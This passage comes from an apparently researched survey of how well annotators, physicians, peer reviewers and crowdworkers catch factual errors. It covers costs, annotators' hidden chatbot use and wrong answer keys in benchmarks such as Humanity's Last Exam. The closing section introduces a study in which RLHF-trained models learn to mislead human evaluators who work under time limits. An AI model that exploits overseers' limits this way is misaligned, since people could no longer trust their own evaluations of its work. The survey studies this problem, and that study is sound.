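The published labels therefore missed real errors and may also have included some false ones. The 78% covers only sections that the judge had flagged, so it is not a miss rate. This is also not an audit of MedExpert, which focused on clinical harm and had narrower guidelines. The extra errors included one about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, which hardly affects a patient's safety, and one about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure, which could affect it.

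Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found a similar problem in DeFacto, a collection of news summaries. DeFacto's annotators had written explanations of what was unfaithful in each summary. The researchers rewrote the explanations for 1,650 summaries as lists of separate errors, then asked GPT-4o to suggest as many further errors as it could. The researchers themselves reviewed its suggestions.

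The number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original explanations had covered at most 76% of them. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent, 128 contained an error. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries from the whole collection because they could not decide whether a suggestion was right. One said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the International Space Station, while the source said only that it was time for him to leave. Of the 500 summaries labelled consistent, 284 kept that label and stayed in the dataset.

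Two people separately reviewed the suggestions for 150 examples and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Their agreement was much higher than that of Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators, probably because the reviewers could compare a short summary with its source.

Even 2,131 is probably too low. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues later tested GPT-4o and three other models on the finished dataset, the errors the models missed most often were true details absent from the source, such as the correct name of an asteroid. When people replaced such details with false ones, the model detected 88% of the false ones. GPT-4o probably left many true but unsupported details out of its suggestions for the same reason.

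### Readers tested on known errors

Other experiments test whether readers catch errors that the researchers already know about. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one such experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed the errors in each of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

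According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. About two thirds of the faulty drafts went out uncorrected, so physicians must often have edited a draft and still left the error in it. But they were answering patients rather than marking every mistake, so some may have noticed an error and thought it too small to fix. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

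Medical journals ran larger experiments long before chatbots. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* inserted eight errors into a paper the journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used planted errors in a trial of reviewer training with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, reports that the trial's three papers each contained nine major and five minor planted errors, and that reviewers found an average of about three of the major ones.

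These averages probably understate how many errors the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had unknowingly reviewed a paper with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. Reviewers can stop once they have enough reasons to reject a paper, but annotators have to check the whole answer.

Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

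| Study | Readers | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil and Freedman | First-pass annotators | Mostly natural errors in chatbot answers | 21% |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians | Four faulty drafts among 18 | 33% corrected |
| Godlee and colleagues | Peer reviewers | Eight planted in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Peer reviewers | Nine major ones planted in each of three papers | About a third |
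| Study cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* | Peer reviewers | Natural reporting deficiencies | About 20% |
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | DeFacto's original annotators | Natural errors in news summaries | At most 76% |

The first five figures are similar partly by coincidence, since the readers had very different tasks. But it would be hard to argue from these figures that qualified people usually find most of the errors in a long text.

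### Planted and natural errors as tests

The table does not show whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, because no study in it gave the same readers both kinds and compared the results. Planted errors have the advantage that researchers know where they are and can choose their type. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on scientific manuscripts with changed numbers, exaggerated claims and reversed trends. In one case it changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times but left the original figure in the results. Giving such manuscripts to people would show which types of error they miss.

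A careful reader could catch a contradiction planted in a manuscript without looking anything up, but a wrong date in a chatbot's answer often conflicts with nothing else in the answer. Annotators might therefore find most planted contradictions and still miss most wrong dates.

Having a model write the planted errors may make them more realistic, but researchers then have to check that the model inserted them. In Cecil and Freedman's data, neither the annotators nor the judge flagged 35 sections that should have contained an inserted error. Some of these errors may have been very hard to spot, or the model may have failed to insert them.

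Natural errors are more representative, but researchers can only use the ones that somebody has already found. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) takes them from published corrections and tests language models on both natural and synthetic errors. Researchers could do something similar with chatbot answers by taking a natural error that adjudicators have confirmed, such as the one about ulcerative colitis, and inserting it into other answers. They would know where the error was, and it would still be the kind of mistake that a chatbot makes. The method would not test errors that everyone has missed so far.

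### Why people miss errors

Longer answers contain more errors, so annotators miss more of them even if they read just as carefully. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for biographies of different lengths. In the 100-word biographies 94.5% of the facts were right, compared with 90.5% in the 500-word ones. If the longer biographies contained five times as many facts, they contained nearly nine times as many errors, and an annotator who always found 21% of errors would miss nearly nine times as many.

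Annotators may also miss a larger share of errors in longer answers. In GPT-4o's biographies, 97% of the facts in the first sentence were right, compared with 91% in the rest. Annotators who start carefully and then skim would read the most accurate part most closely. Finding one error also doesn't help much in finding the next, because a fact was only slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was. The evidence from factual annotation is suggestive but indirect. Valjakka and colleagues found more disagreement between people and LLM judges on longer answers, and Chen and colleagues tentatively blamed long sources for their annotators' mistakes. Neither study tested this directly by putting the same error into a short and a long answer.

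A tired annotator may miss an error even in a short answer. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for occasional signals, as radar operators do, begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. This finding may not apply to annotators because, unlike radar operators, they can go back and reread. Cecil and Freedman mention fatigue as a possible cause of mistakes but did not measure it. Annotators saw most of the answers in shuffled order, so if the records include times, one could compare each person's recall early and late in a session.

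People searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of the weapons when they are rare. A simple model from signal detection theory shows how the same could happen with factual errors, even if annotators never lose concentration.

Suppose that each section gives the annotator some feeling of doubt, *x*. For correct sections, *x* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty sections, the mean is *d*. If the annotator expects a share *p* of sections to be faulty, and marks a section only when it is more likely to be faulty than correct, the doubt has to exceed

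$$c=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The smaller *p* is, the more doubt the annotator needs. For *d* = 2, the results are:

| Share of sections expected to be faulty | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |

The annotator is equally good at telling faulty sections from correct ones in every row. Only the expectation changes, and with it the threshold.

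Cecil and Freedman's results fit this pattern. In their guidelines, they told annotators to expect many sections, perhaps most, to be accurate. Annotators marked roughly 10% of the sections, while medical experts judged about 40% to be faulty. A strict threshold would produce this low recall with high precision, but so would a lack of knowledge. GPT-5 was also told in its prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one, yet its recall was more than three times as high as the annotators'. A better test would give several groups the same text but tell each group to expect a different number of errors.

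The evidence on the effect of style is more direct. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to sound cautious and uncertain and another to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then said whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate the truth.

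The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, perhaps because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Complicated language hardly changed the crowdworkers' error rates.

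This experiment compared error rates, so it does not show exactly how many errors each crowdworker missed, and false alarms may have offset some misses. The researchers also admit that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. But because they varied the tone deliberately, the study is better evidence of tone's effect than a comparison of existing assertive and cautious answers would be.

Annotators' general impressions of a response also seem to affect their factual judgments. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in a response when Hosking and colleagues showed it with the wrong request, although being off topic does not make a statement false. A good impression could lead annotators to miss real errors. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) found that false news can be harder to recognise when ChatGPT wrote it than when a person wrote something with the same meaning,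 but it tested whole news items, not single errors in mostly correct text.

### Possible remedies

Annotators cannot skip a fact if they have to judge each one separately. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, three people with internet access judged 786 facts this way and reached a kappa of 0.77, far above the alpha of 0.15 for whole sections of medical answers. Both figures measure agreement between annotators, not the share of errors they found. Cecil and Freedman's annotators already worked section by section, so units probably need to be smaller than a paragraph to make much difference.

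The main drawback is the time it takes. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the biographies contained about 60 facts each after the first sentence. At two minutes per fact, one annotator would need about two hours to check one answer.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide signs of an error. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines include a chatbot's advice on killing parasites in pork by freezing it for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F or 20 days at 5°F. The numbers are suspicious when read together, because colder meat should need less time. An annotator who saw only one of them would have to look it up.

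Short sessions have little downside and should help if fatigue is a serious problem. To reduce fatigue, Cecil and Freedman limited adjudicators to four tasks per batch, with one to six sections in each task. They did not compare this with longer sessions, so their study can't be used to estimate the benefit.

Ordinary attention checks are too easy to measure the share of factual errors that annotators catch, so a useful check has to resemble those errors. In Hosking and colleagues' main survey, annotators correctly gave the off-topic response the lower rating more than 97% of the time. Yet in the experiment on tone, which used a similar set-up, crowdworkers still underestimated the number of factual errors.

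Measuring one person's recall also requires many planted errors. If true recall is about 20%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 65 planted errors. Annotators who learn that errors are common may also lower their threshold for marking one. In the model above, raising the expected share of faulty sections from 5% to 20% nearly doubles recall. Planted errors could therefore improve the labels, but the measured recall would be too high for a project that doesn't use them.

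If each annotator finds 21% of the errors independently, two will find 38% between them, and it takes seven to find 80%. In practice it would take more, because people tend to miss the same errors. If three independent annotators decide by majority vote, they will catch only 11% of the errors, fewer than one annotator finds alone, because at least two have to find the same error. Extra annotators help only if a reviewer considers every section that any of them marked.

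A model can replace several of these annotators. Gemini's recall was 59%, about what four independent annotators would achieve together. Someone still has to review the model's suggestions, which can be expensive. Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour and fact-checkers about $30.

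## Whether domain experts label better than crowdworkers

Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners more than four times as much per hour as fact-checkers, and most crowdworkers earn less than either. Whether higher pay buys better labels depends on what makes someone an expert. For example, the chatbot claimed that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can cause greasy stools. A gastroenterologist would know that this is usually wrong for ulcerative colitis. A trained annotator may know nothing about either disease, but has learned to check each item in a list separately. A fact-checker can quickly find a reliable medical source and recognise an unreliable one. Subject knowledge, annotation training and skill in finding sources could each improve the labels, but most comparisons of "experts" with crowdworkers test only one of them.

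### News summaries and stories

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had five crowdworkers and three experts rate the same summaries, generated by 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. The experts had written papers about automatic summarization, so they understood the rating criteria well but had no special knowledge of the news. Everyone rated four qualities, including consistency with the article, on a five-point scale.

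Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and only 0.41 for the experts. The experts then went back over their largest disagreements with each other's scores in view, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Their higher agreement therefore came from the review, and the crowdworkers had no such review. But the two groups were also measuring different things, since the correlation between their average scores was close to 0. Three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover show the problem:

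| Summary | Experts' score for consistency | Crowdworkers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Factual errors and unclear pronouns | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The crowdworkers rated the inaccurate summary as more consistent with the article than the repetitive one. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that a general impression of quality influenced all four ratings. The near-zero correlation may exaggerate how much experts and crowdworkers disagree about factual errors, because most systems averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, so there were few inconsistent summaries to identify.

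*LongEval* (2023) tested people on errors that researchers had planted in summaries of short stories, where no professional knowledge could help. Experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) were right 62% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The freelancers probably did better because they read more carefully.

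In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers applied coding rules from published research to both easy and difficult texts. The human coders agreed with each other less on the harder tasks, but at every level of difficulty the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the coders agreed with each other. Screening and instructions can close much of this gap, as in FRANK, where the majority label of trained crowdworkers agreed closely with an expert's.

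### News articles and fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues tested research skill by comparing three fact-checkers with 1,128 laypeople. The fact-checkers had over 2,000 hours of fact-checking experience between them. They read each of the 207 articles in full and looked for evidence, spending up to 30 minutes per article in an initial trial. The laypeople each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and spent an average of 36 seconds on each. Both groups rated qualities such as how true, accurate and reliable each article was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score.

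The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or not sure) for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. The average correlation between their scores was 0.62, with 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

The researchers then averaged the scores of small groups of laypeople, half Democrats and half Republicans. When the laypeople could see who had published the article, the average of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

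This does not mean that 22 laypeople are better than one fact-checker. The 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, while the 0.62 compares fact-checkers one to one, and an average contains less noise than a single person's scores. If every pair of fact-checkers has a correlation *r*, then a fourth fact-checker's correlation with the average of the other three is

$$\frac{3r}{\sqrt{3+6r}}$$

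which is 0.72 for *r* = 0.62. One more fact-checker would probably have matched the average better than the whole crowd did.

Most of the headlines were implausible, so the laypeople could often guess correctly from the wording or the publisher. Annotators of chatbot answers lack this advantage, since a false claim, such as that Marie Curie died in 1936, can sound as plausible as the true one. Allen and colleagues also warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the group did well.

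### Chatbot answers

For *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 people from 32 fields wrote questions from their own work and judged AI systems' answers to them. Each had a formal education in the field and at least three years' experience. They were also crowdworkers, recruited through the platform Prolific for $15 an hour. So a project that can verify people's qualifications may be able to hire subject experts at close to crowdworker rates, at least in common fields.

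These experts marked just over half of the claims as "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be confident about a claim in a short time, even in one's own field. Only one expert judged each claim, so agreement between experts can't be measured. The researchers checked the labels on answers to 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew themselves, and agreed with over 85% of the labels for most of the qualities rated. But they were reviewing existing labels, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had labelled the claims afresh.

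In HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians decided whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion, such as whether it asked for missing information. OpenAI reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, a simple agreement rate of 77.5%. OpenAI's figures are probably lower because its score gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, although physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians who chose labels at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time, so 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

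Strict and lenient physicians were not the main cause, since differences between individuals explained just 2.4% of the variation in labels. Missing information mattered more:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The medical evidence is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, unsettled medicine made no difference to how much physicians disagreed. Perhaps physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the criteria describe what a good reply should do, so HealthBench is weaker evidence about plain factual errors.

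Legal experts don't agree much better. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), lawyers, law graduates and law students attended a training session and judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.651, which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions. *Place Matters* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.66 between two annotators who labelled hallucinations in models' legal answers, and describes this as substantial agreement.

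| Study | Experts | Main expertise tested | Same task for crowdworkers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | Summarization researchers | Rating criteria | Yes |
| *LongEval* | Professional writers | Careful reading | Yes |
| Allen and colleagues | Fact-checkers | Finding sources | No, they saw only headlines and opening sentences |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Professionals in 32 fields | Subject knowledge | No comparison group |
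| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians | Subject knowledge | No comparison group |

None of these studies had subject experts and crowdworkers label the same chatbot claims with the same time and tools. The main argument for hiring experts is therefore that other people could not judge some kinds of claims.

### Where crowdworkers are enough

Crowdworkers do well at comparing short texts. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), they checked whether summaries contained particular small facts, without having to know whether the facts were true, and reached an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.49 in *SummEval*. The trained assistants who reviewed the labels in *HalluTruthQA-4K* could also rely on verified answers, and they agreed closely with the domain experts. James likewise concludes that combined labels from non-experts can be reliable for general tasks, but that legal texts often need experts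 who can apply specialised concepts.

Annotators who are given a source may still need domain knowledge to judge a claim if the source uses unfamiliar terms. In one of Malaviya and colleagues' examples, an answer recommends calcium carbonate for making water less acidic, and the cited source recommends alkalis but does not mention calcium carbonate. The expert judged the claim fully supported. An automatic checker rejected it, and an annotator who did not know that calcium carbonate is an alkali could reasonably do the same.

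Matching words can also mislead annotators. Another of their sample answers, about illegally obtained evidence, cites the US Supreme Court's ruling in *James v. Illinois* and adds that the Court reaffirmed it in *United States v. Havens* and "446 US 620". The passage beside the claim includes the words "We reaffirm this assessment", so a crowdworker might well mark the claim as supported. But the Court decided *Havens* in 1980 and *James* in 1990, so *Havens* cannot have reaffirmed *James*, and "446 US 620" is the reference number for *Havens*. A lawyer is much more likely than a crowdworker to think of checking this, though anyone could look it up.

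A single passage may not settle a claim about standards of practice or one on which the evidence conflicts. An annotator who finds one trial in favour of a treatment also needs to know whether larger trials found otherwise and whether current guidelines still recommend it. Subject knowledge helps annotators decide which sources to rely on.

### What 1,000 labelled claims cost

The price of a label depends on hourly pay, the time per claim, the number of annotators and how much of their work is unusable. Malaviya and colleagues' experts averaged 13.83 minutes per answer and answers averaged 5.79 claims, or about 2.4 minutes per claim. The table uses that time for other annotators unless a study suggests a different one. For crowdworkers, it uses Prolific's recommended rate of $12 an hour, as given in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Some projects pay more, such as *Using Cognitive Models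 to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which paid crowdworkers $16 an hour to assess legal evidence. The rates for general practitioners and fact-checkers come from Cecil and Freedman.

| Who labels each claim | Pay per hour | Minutes per label | Cost of 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject expert from Prolific | $15 | 2.4 | $600 |
| Ten laypeople judging headlines, as in Allen and colleagues | $9 | 0.6 | $900 |
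| One fact-checker | $30 | 2.4 | $1,200 |
| Three crowdworkers | $12 | 2.4 | $1,400 |
| Three crowdworkers, after discarding 56% of the work | $12 | 2.4 | $3,300 |
| One general practitioner | $130 | 2.4 | $5,200 |
| One fact-checker researching each claim for half an hour | $30 | 30 | $15,000 |

These rough figures leave out platform fees, training and review. The 2.4 minutes may be too long for a simple true-or-false label, because Malaviya and colleagues' experts also rated the cited evidence and corrected the claims. But 2.4 minutes is probably too short for a claim that needs a proper search. The last row shows that research time can matter more than the hourly rate.

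The 56% comes from *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), in which people decided whether "they" was singular or plural. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels and were right 80.8% of the time. The paper reports that crowdworkers were still cheaper per correct label, at $59.82 per 100, but this is based on the original $40.98 price. That figure implies the crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time, so at the higher price, 100 correct labels would cost about $136, compared with $85 for the students.

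A project could also use crowdworkers to screen claims for experts. If three crowdworkers each labelled 1,000 claims and a general practitioner reviewed the 20% that at least one of them marked as errors, the labelling would cost about $2,500, less than half the price of having the practitioner label everything. But the practitioner would never see the errors that all three missed, and those are likely to be the ones that require medical knowledge.

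Labels cost far more when experts first have to write the correct answers. Two experts spent 170 to 250 hours writing or verifying the correct answers for *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of legal hallucinations. At the general practitioners' rate, that time would cost $22,000 to $33,000.

### Memory and evidence

Experts may judge from memory, which can be out of date, and they can disagree about good practice. The medical adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's study judged from their own knowledge and agreed little more than chance would predict. Individual experts can also be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline abnormality. James adds that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely because they share biases.

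A project can require experts to cite evidence, for example by linking to a guideline and quoting the relevant sentence. A reviewer can then check whether the guideline is current and whether it settles the claim. This would expose some outdated beliefs, but it would not produce full agreement. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers had to provide evidence and still reached a kappa of only 0.38. The researchers discussed the early disagreements with them and found reasoned differences of opinion rather than careless mistakes.

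Choosing the evidence also takes expertise. The experts in Malaviya and colleagues' study did not consider the source fully reliable for about 51% of medical claims, and one answer about breast cancer relied on a blog comment. It would be sensible for a fact-checker to find the sources and a subject expert to decide which apply. A second expert should then settle any dispute. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, disputed labels went back to the expert who had made them, so a mistaken but confident expert could repeat the mistake.

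### Annotators who use chatbots

Experts and crowdworkers alike may get their labels from a language model without saying so. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used one for a summarizing task. Later studies suggest that the problem varies greatly by platform and task. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably had not written themselves, despite measures to deter them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for fully automated respondents among 5,200 participants on ten platforms. Automated respondents made up 11% to 16% of the participants on MTurk and 1% or less elsewhere. Differences between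 platforms in the quality of human respondents were a much bigger problem.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers had noticed the use of language models, mainly from writing style and unusually fast completion. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

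All these figures concern surveys or written answers. An annotator who clicks "error" or "correct" leaves no prose and hardly any keystrokes, so hidden AI use is harder to detect. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a labelling study, banned AI, blocked known browser agents and excluded labels from people who had selected and copied the text. Someone could still photograph the screen. A planned trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) would study AI use among about 3,000 Prolific participants on tasks that include data labelling, with pay varied at random.

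Hidden chatbot use can affect a majority vote even when few annotators do it. Suppose three annotators label each claim, and some of them copy their labels from the same chatbot. If 9% of annotators do this, the chatbot determines the majority label for about 2% of claims. If 40% do, it determines about 35%. Agreement between the annotators would rise, and if the project later scored the same chatbot against these labels, it would partly be comparing the chatbot with itself.

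Accuracy tests may not screen out annotators who use AI, and a demanding one could favour them. In the keystroke study, participants who had probably used AI scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Hiring professionals does not solve the problem either. In a survey of more than 1,000 physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for medicine, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical questions.

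A chatbot's help could improve the labels, since language models can be better than untrained people at checking facts. But when annotators do not disclose this help, researchers do not know which labels it influenced. A project could allow chatbots and have annotators record which one they used for each claim. Researchers could then leave those labels out when they score that chatbot.

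## Claims that exceed the annotators' knowledge

Better pay, training and tools help only if an annotator could judge the claim under the right conditions. Some claims need only more time. Others need a specialist, whom the project may not have, and nobody can judge a few of them.

| Claim | Who could judge it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie gave her Nobel lecture on 11 December 1911. | Almost anyone | A few minutes with a reliable source |
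| A small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports two pairs of tendons. | A few anatomists | Specialist knowledge, or a dissection |
| Microbes live in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. | Nobody yet | A discovery |

Annotators can label the claim that there is life on Europa if their task is to judge whether the evidence supports it. A chatbot that states the claim as fact has overstated what scientists know, even if a spacecraft later finds microbes there. Annotators who must instead judge whether the claim is true can honestly label it only "unknown".

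The claim about hummingbirds causes more trouble in practice. An annotator who searches for an hour and finds nothing can't tell whether nobody has studied the bone or the answer is in an old anatomy journal, because it takes a specialist to know that a question is still open.

### Questions that web search does not settle

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives an idea of how far web search can replace specialist knowledge. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with 65% for people who had or were working towards a PhD in the field. The outsiders could use the whole web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. The specialists' score rises to 74% after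 discounting mistakes identified in retrospect.

Random guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knew each answer or guessed at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%.

Asking more non-specialists would not help much. Suppose three of them answer a question, each with a 34% chance of choosing the right option and a 22% chance of choosing each of the wrong ones. At least two will agree on 64% of questions, but the option they agree on will be right in only 42% of those cases. The true figure is probably lower, because the question writers designed the wrong options to attract non-specialists.

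Annotators have a somewhat different task, since they see a finished answer, often with an explanation, and only have to accept or reject it. An explanation can help if it contains a step the annotator can check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Auditors of GPQA face the same limit. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in several benchmarks by analysing how models of different ability answered each question. It counted all of GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts could not reliably judge them. When the method flagged six of 165 GPQA questions, the researchers suggested that the stronger models had been misled by a plausible wrong option. But strong models would also converge on that option if it were right and the key were wrong.

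That possibility is real. These researchers and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) both took their GPQA questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. The *FindTheFlaws* experts disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198, and *FindTheFlaws* marked those seven as unreliable. One of GPQA's original specialists had also expressed doubt about several of them. Comparing the six flagged questions with these seven would be an easy way to test the explanation about plausible wrong options.

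### The answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam

Harder questions seem to have less reliable answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that now has 2,500 questions, including one about a hummingbird's tail. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

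In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers first gave each question to leading models and generally rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 questions passed this screening, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then chose the best ones, but they did not have to verify the full solutions.

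Rejecting questions that models can answer tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. This is only an illustration, because reviewers would catch some of them and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But it shows how careful contributors could produce a test with many wrong answer keys.

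Several groups have since checked the answer keys. The organisers had students from leading American universities solve 200 questions in full, then discussed the reported errors with the students and question writers until everyone agreed. They removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise on another 200. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used both people and AI to compare biology and chemistry answers with published research. The Decoder reports the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified*.

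| Auditors | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers | Samples of 200 | 15.4% disputed |
| The organisers | A biology, chemistry and health subset | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% sound as published, 46% revised, 28% undecided |

The organisers and FutureHouse disagree partly about what should count against an answer. The organisers say that a reviewer sometimes found a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted. Some questions also rest on the contributors' own experiments, so an auditor may find nothing in the literature to support a correct answer. These are fair objections to relying on a single reviewer. But discussing an answer until everyone agrees can let wrong answers through, because a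 student may give way to an author who knows the subject better and is still wrong.

Zhai and colleagues used more evidence than the other auditors. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts compared the results. When a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the experts chose one or combined them.

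Their 46% includes questions on which only the explanation changed, which doesn't affect scores. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10.0 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up 10.0/38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share. Some of the changes only corrected notation, but the 26% also leaves out the questions that the team couldn't decide.

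GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52%. Models had helped with the review, so some of this gain could come from specialists who favoured the models' answers. However, Zhai and colleagues treated those answers only as supporting evidence.

One of the corrections, on speculative decoding, is also debatable. In this technique, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because a graphics chip calculates a little differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer as a description of real hardware.

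The 689 undecided questions are the clearest case of claims that exceeded the auditors' knowledge. The team left a question undecided if it depended on unstated assumptions, on a dispute between experts, or on expertise the team didn't have. Each one has a tag naming the kind of specialist who might settle it. Annotation projects could copy this by letting annotators choose "I cannot judge this" and say who could. Without that option, they have to guess, and their guesses look the same as considered labels.

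### Judging against the clock

An annotator who has only three minutes may not check even a claim that anyone could check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train models on the approval of people who work under such limits. In the usual form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), one model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and developers then train another model to produce answers that the predictor rates highly.

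The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

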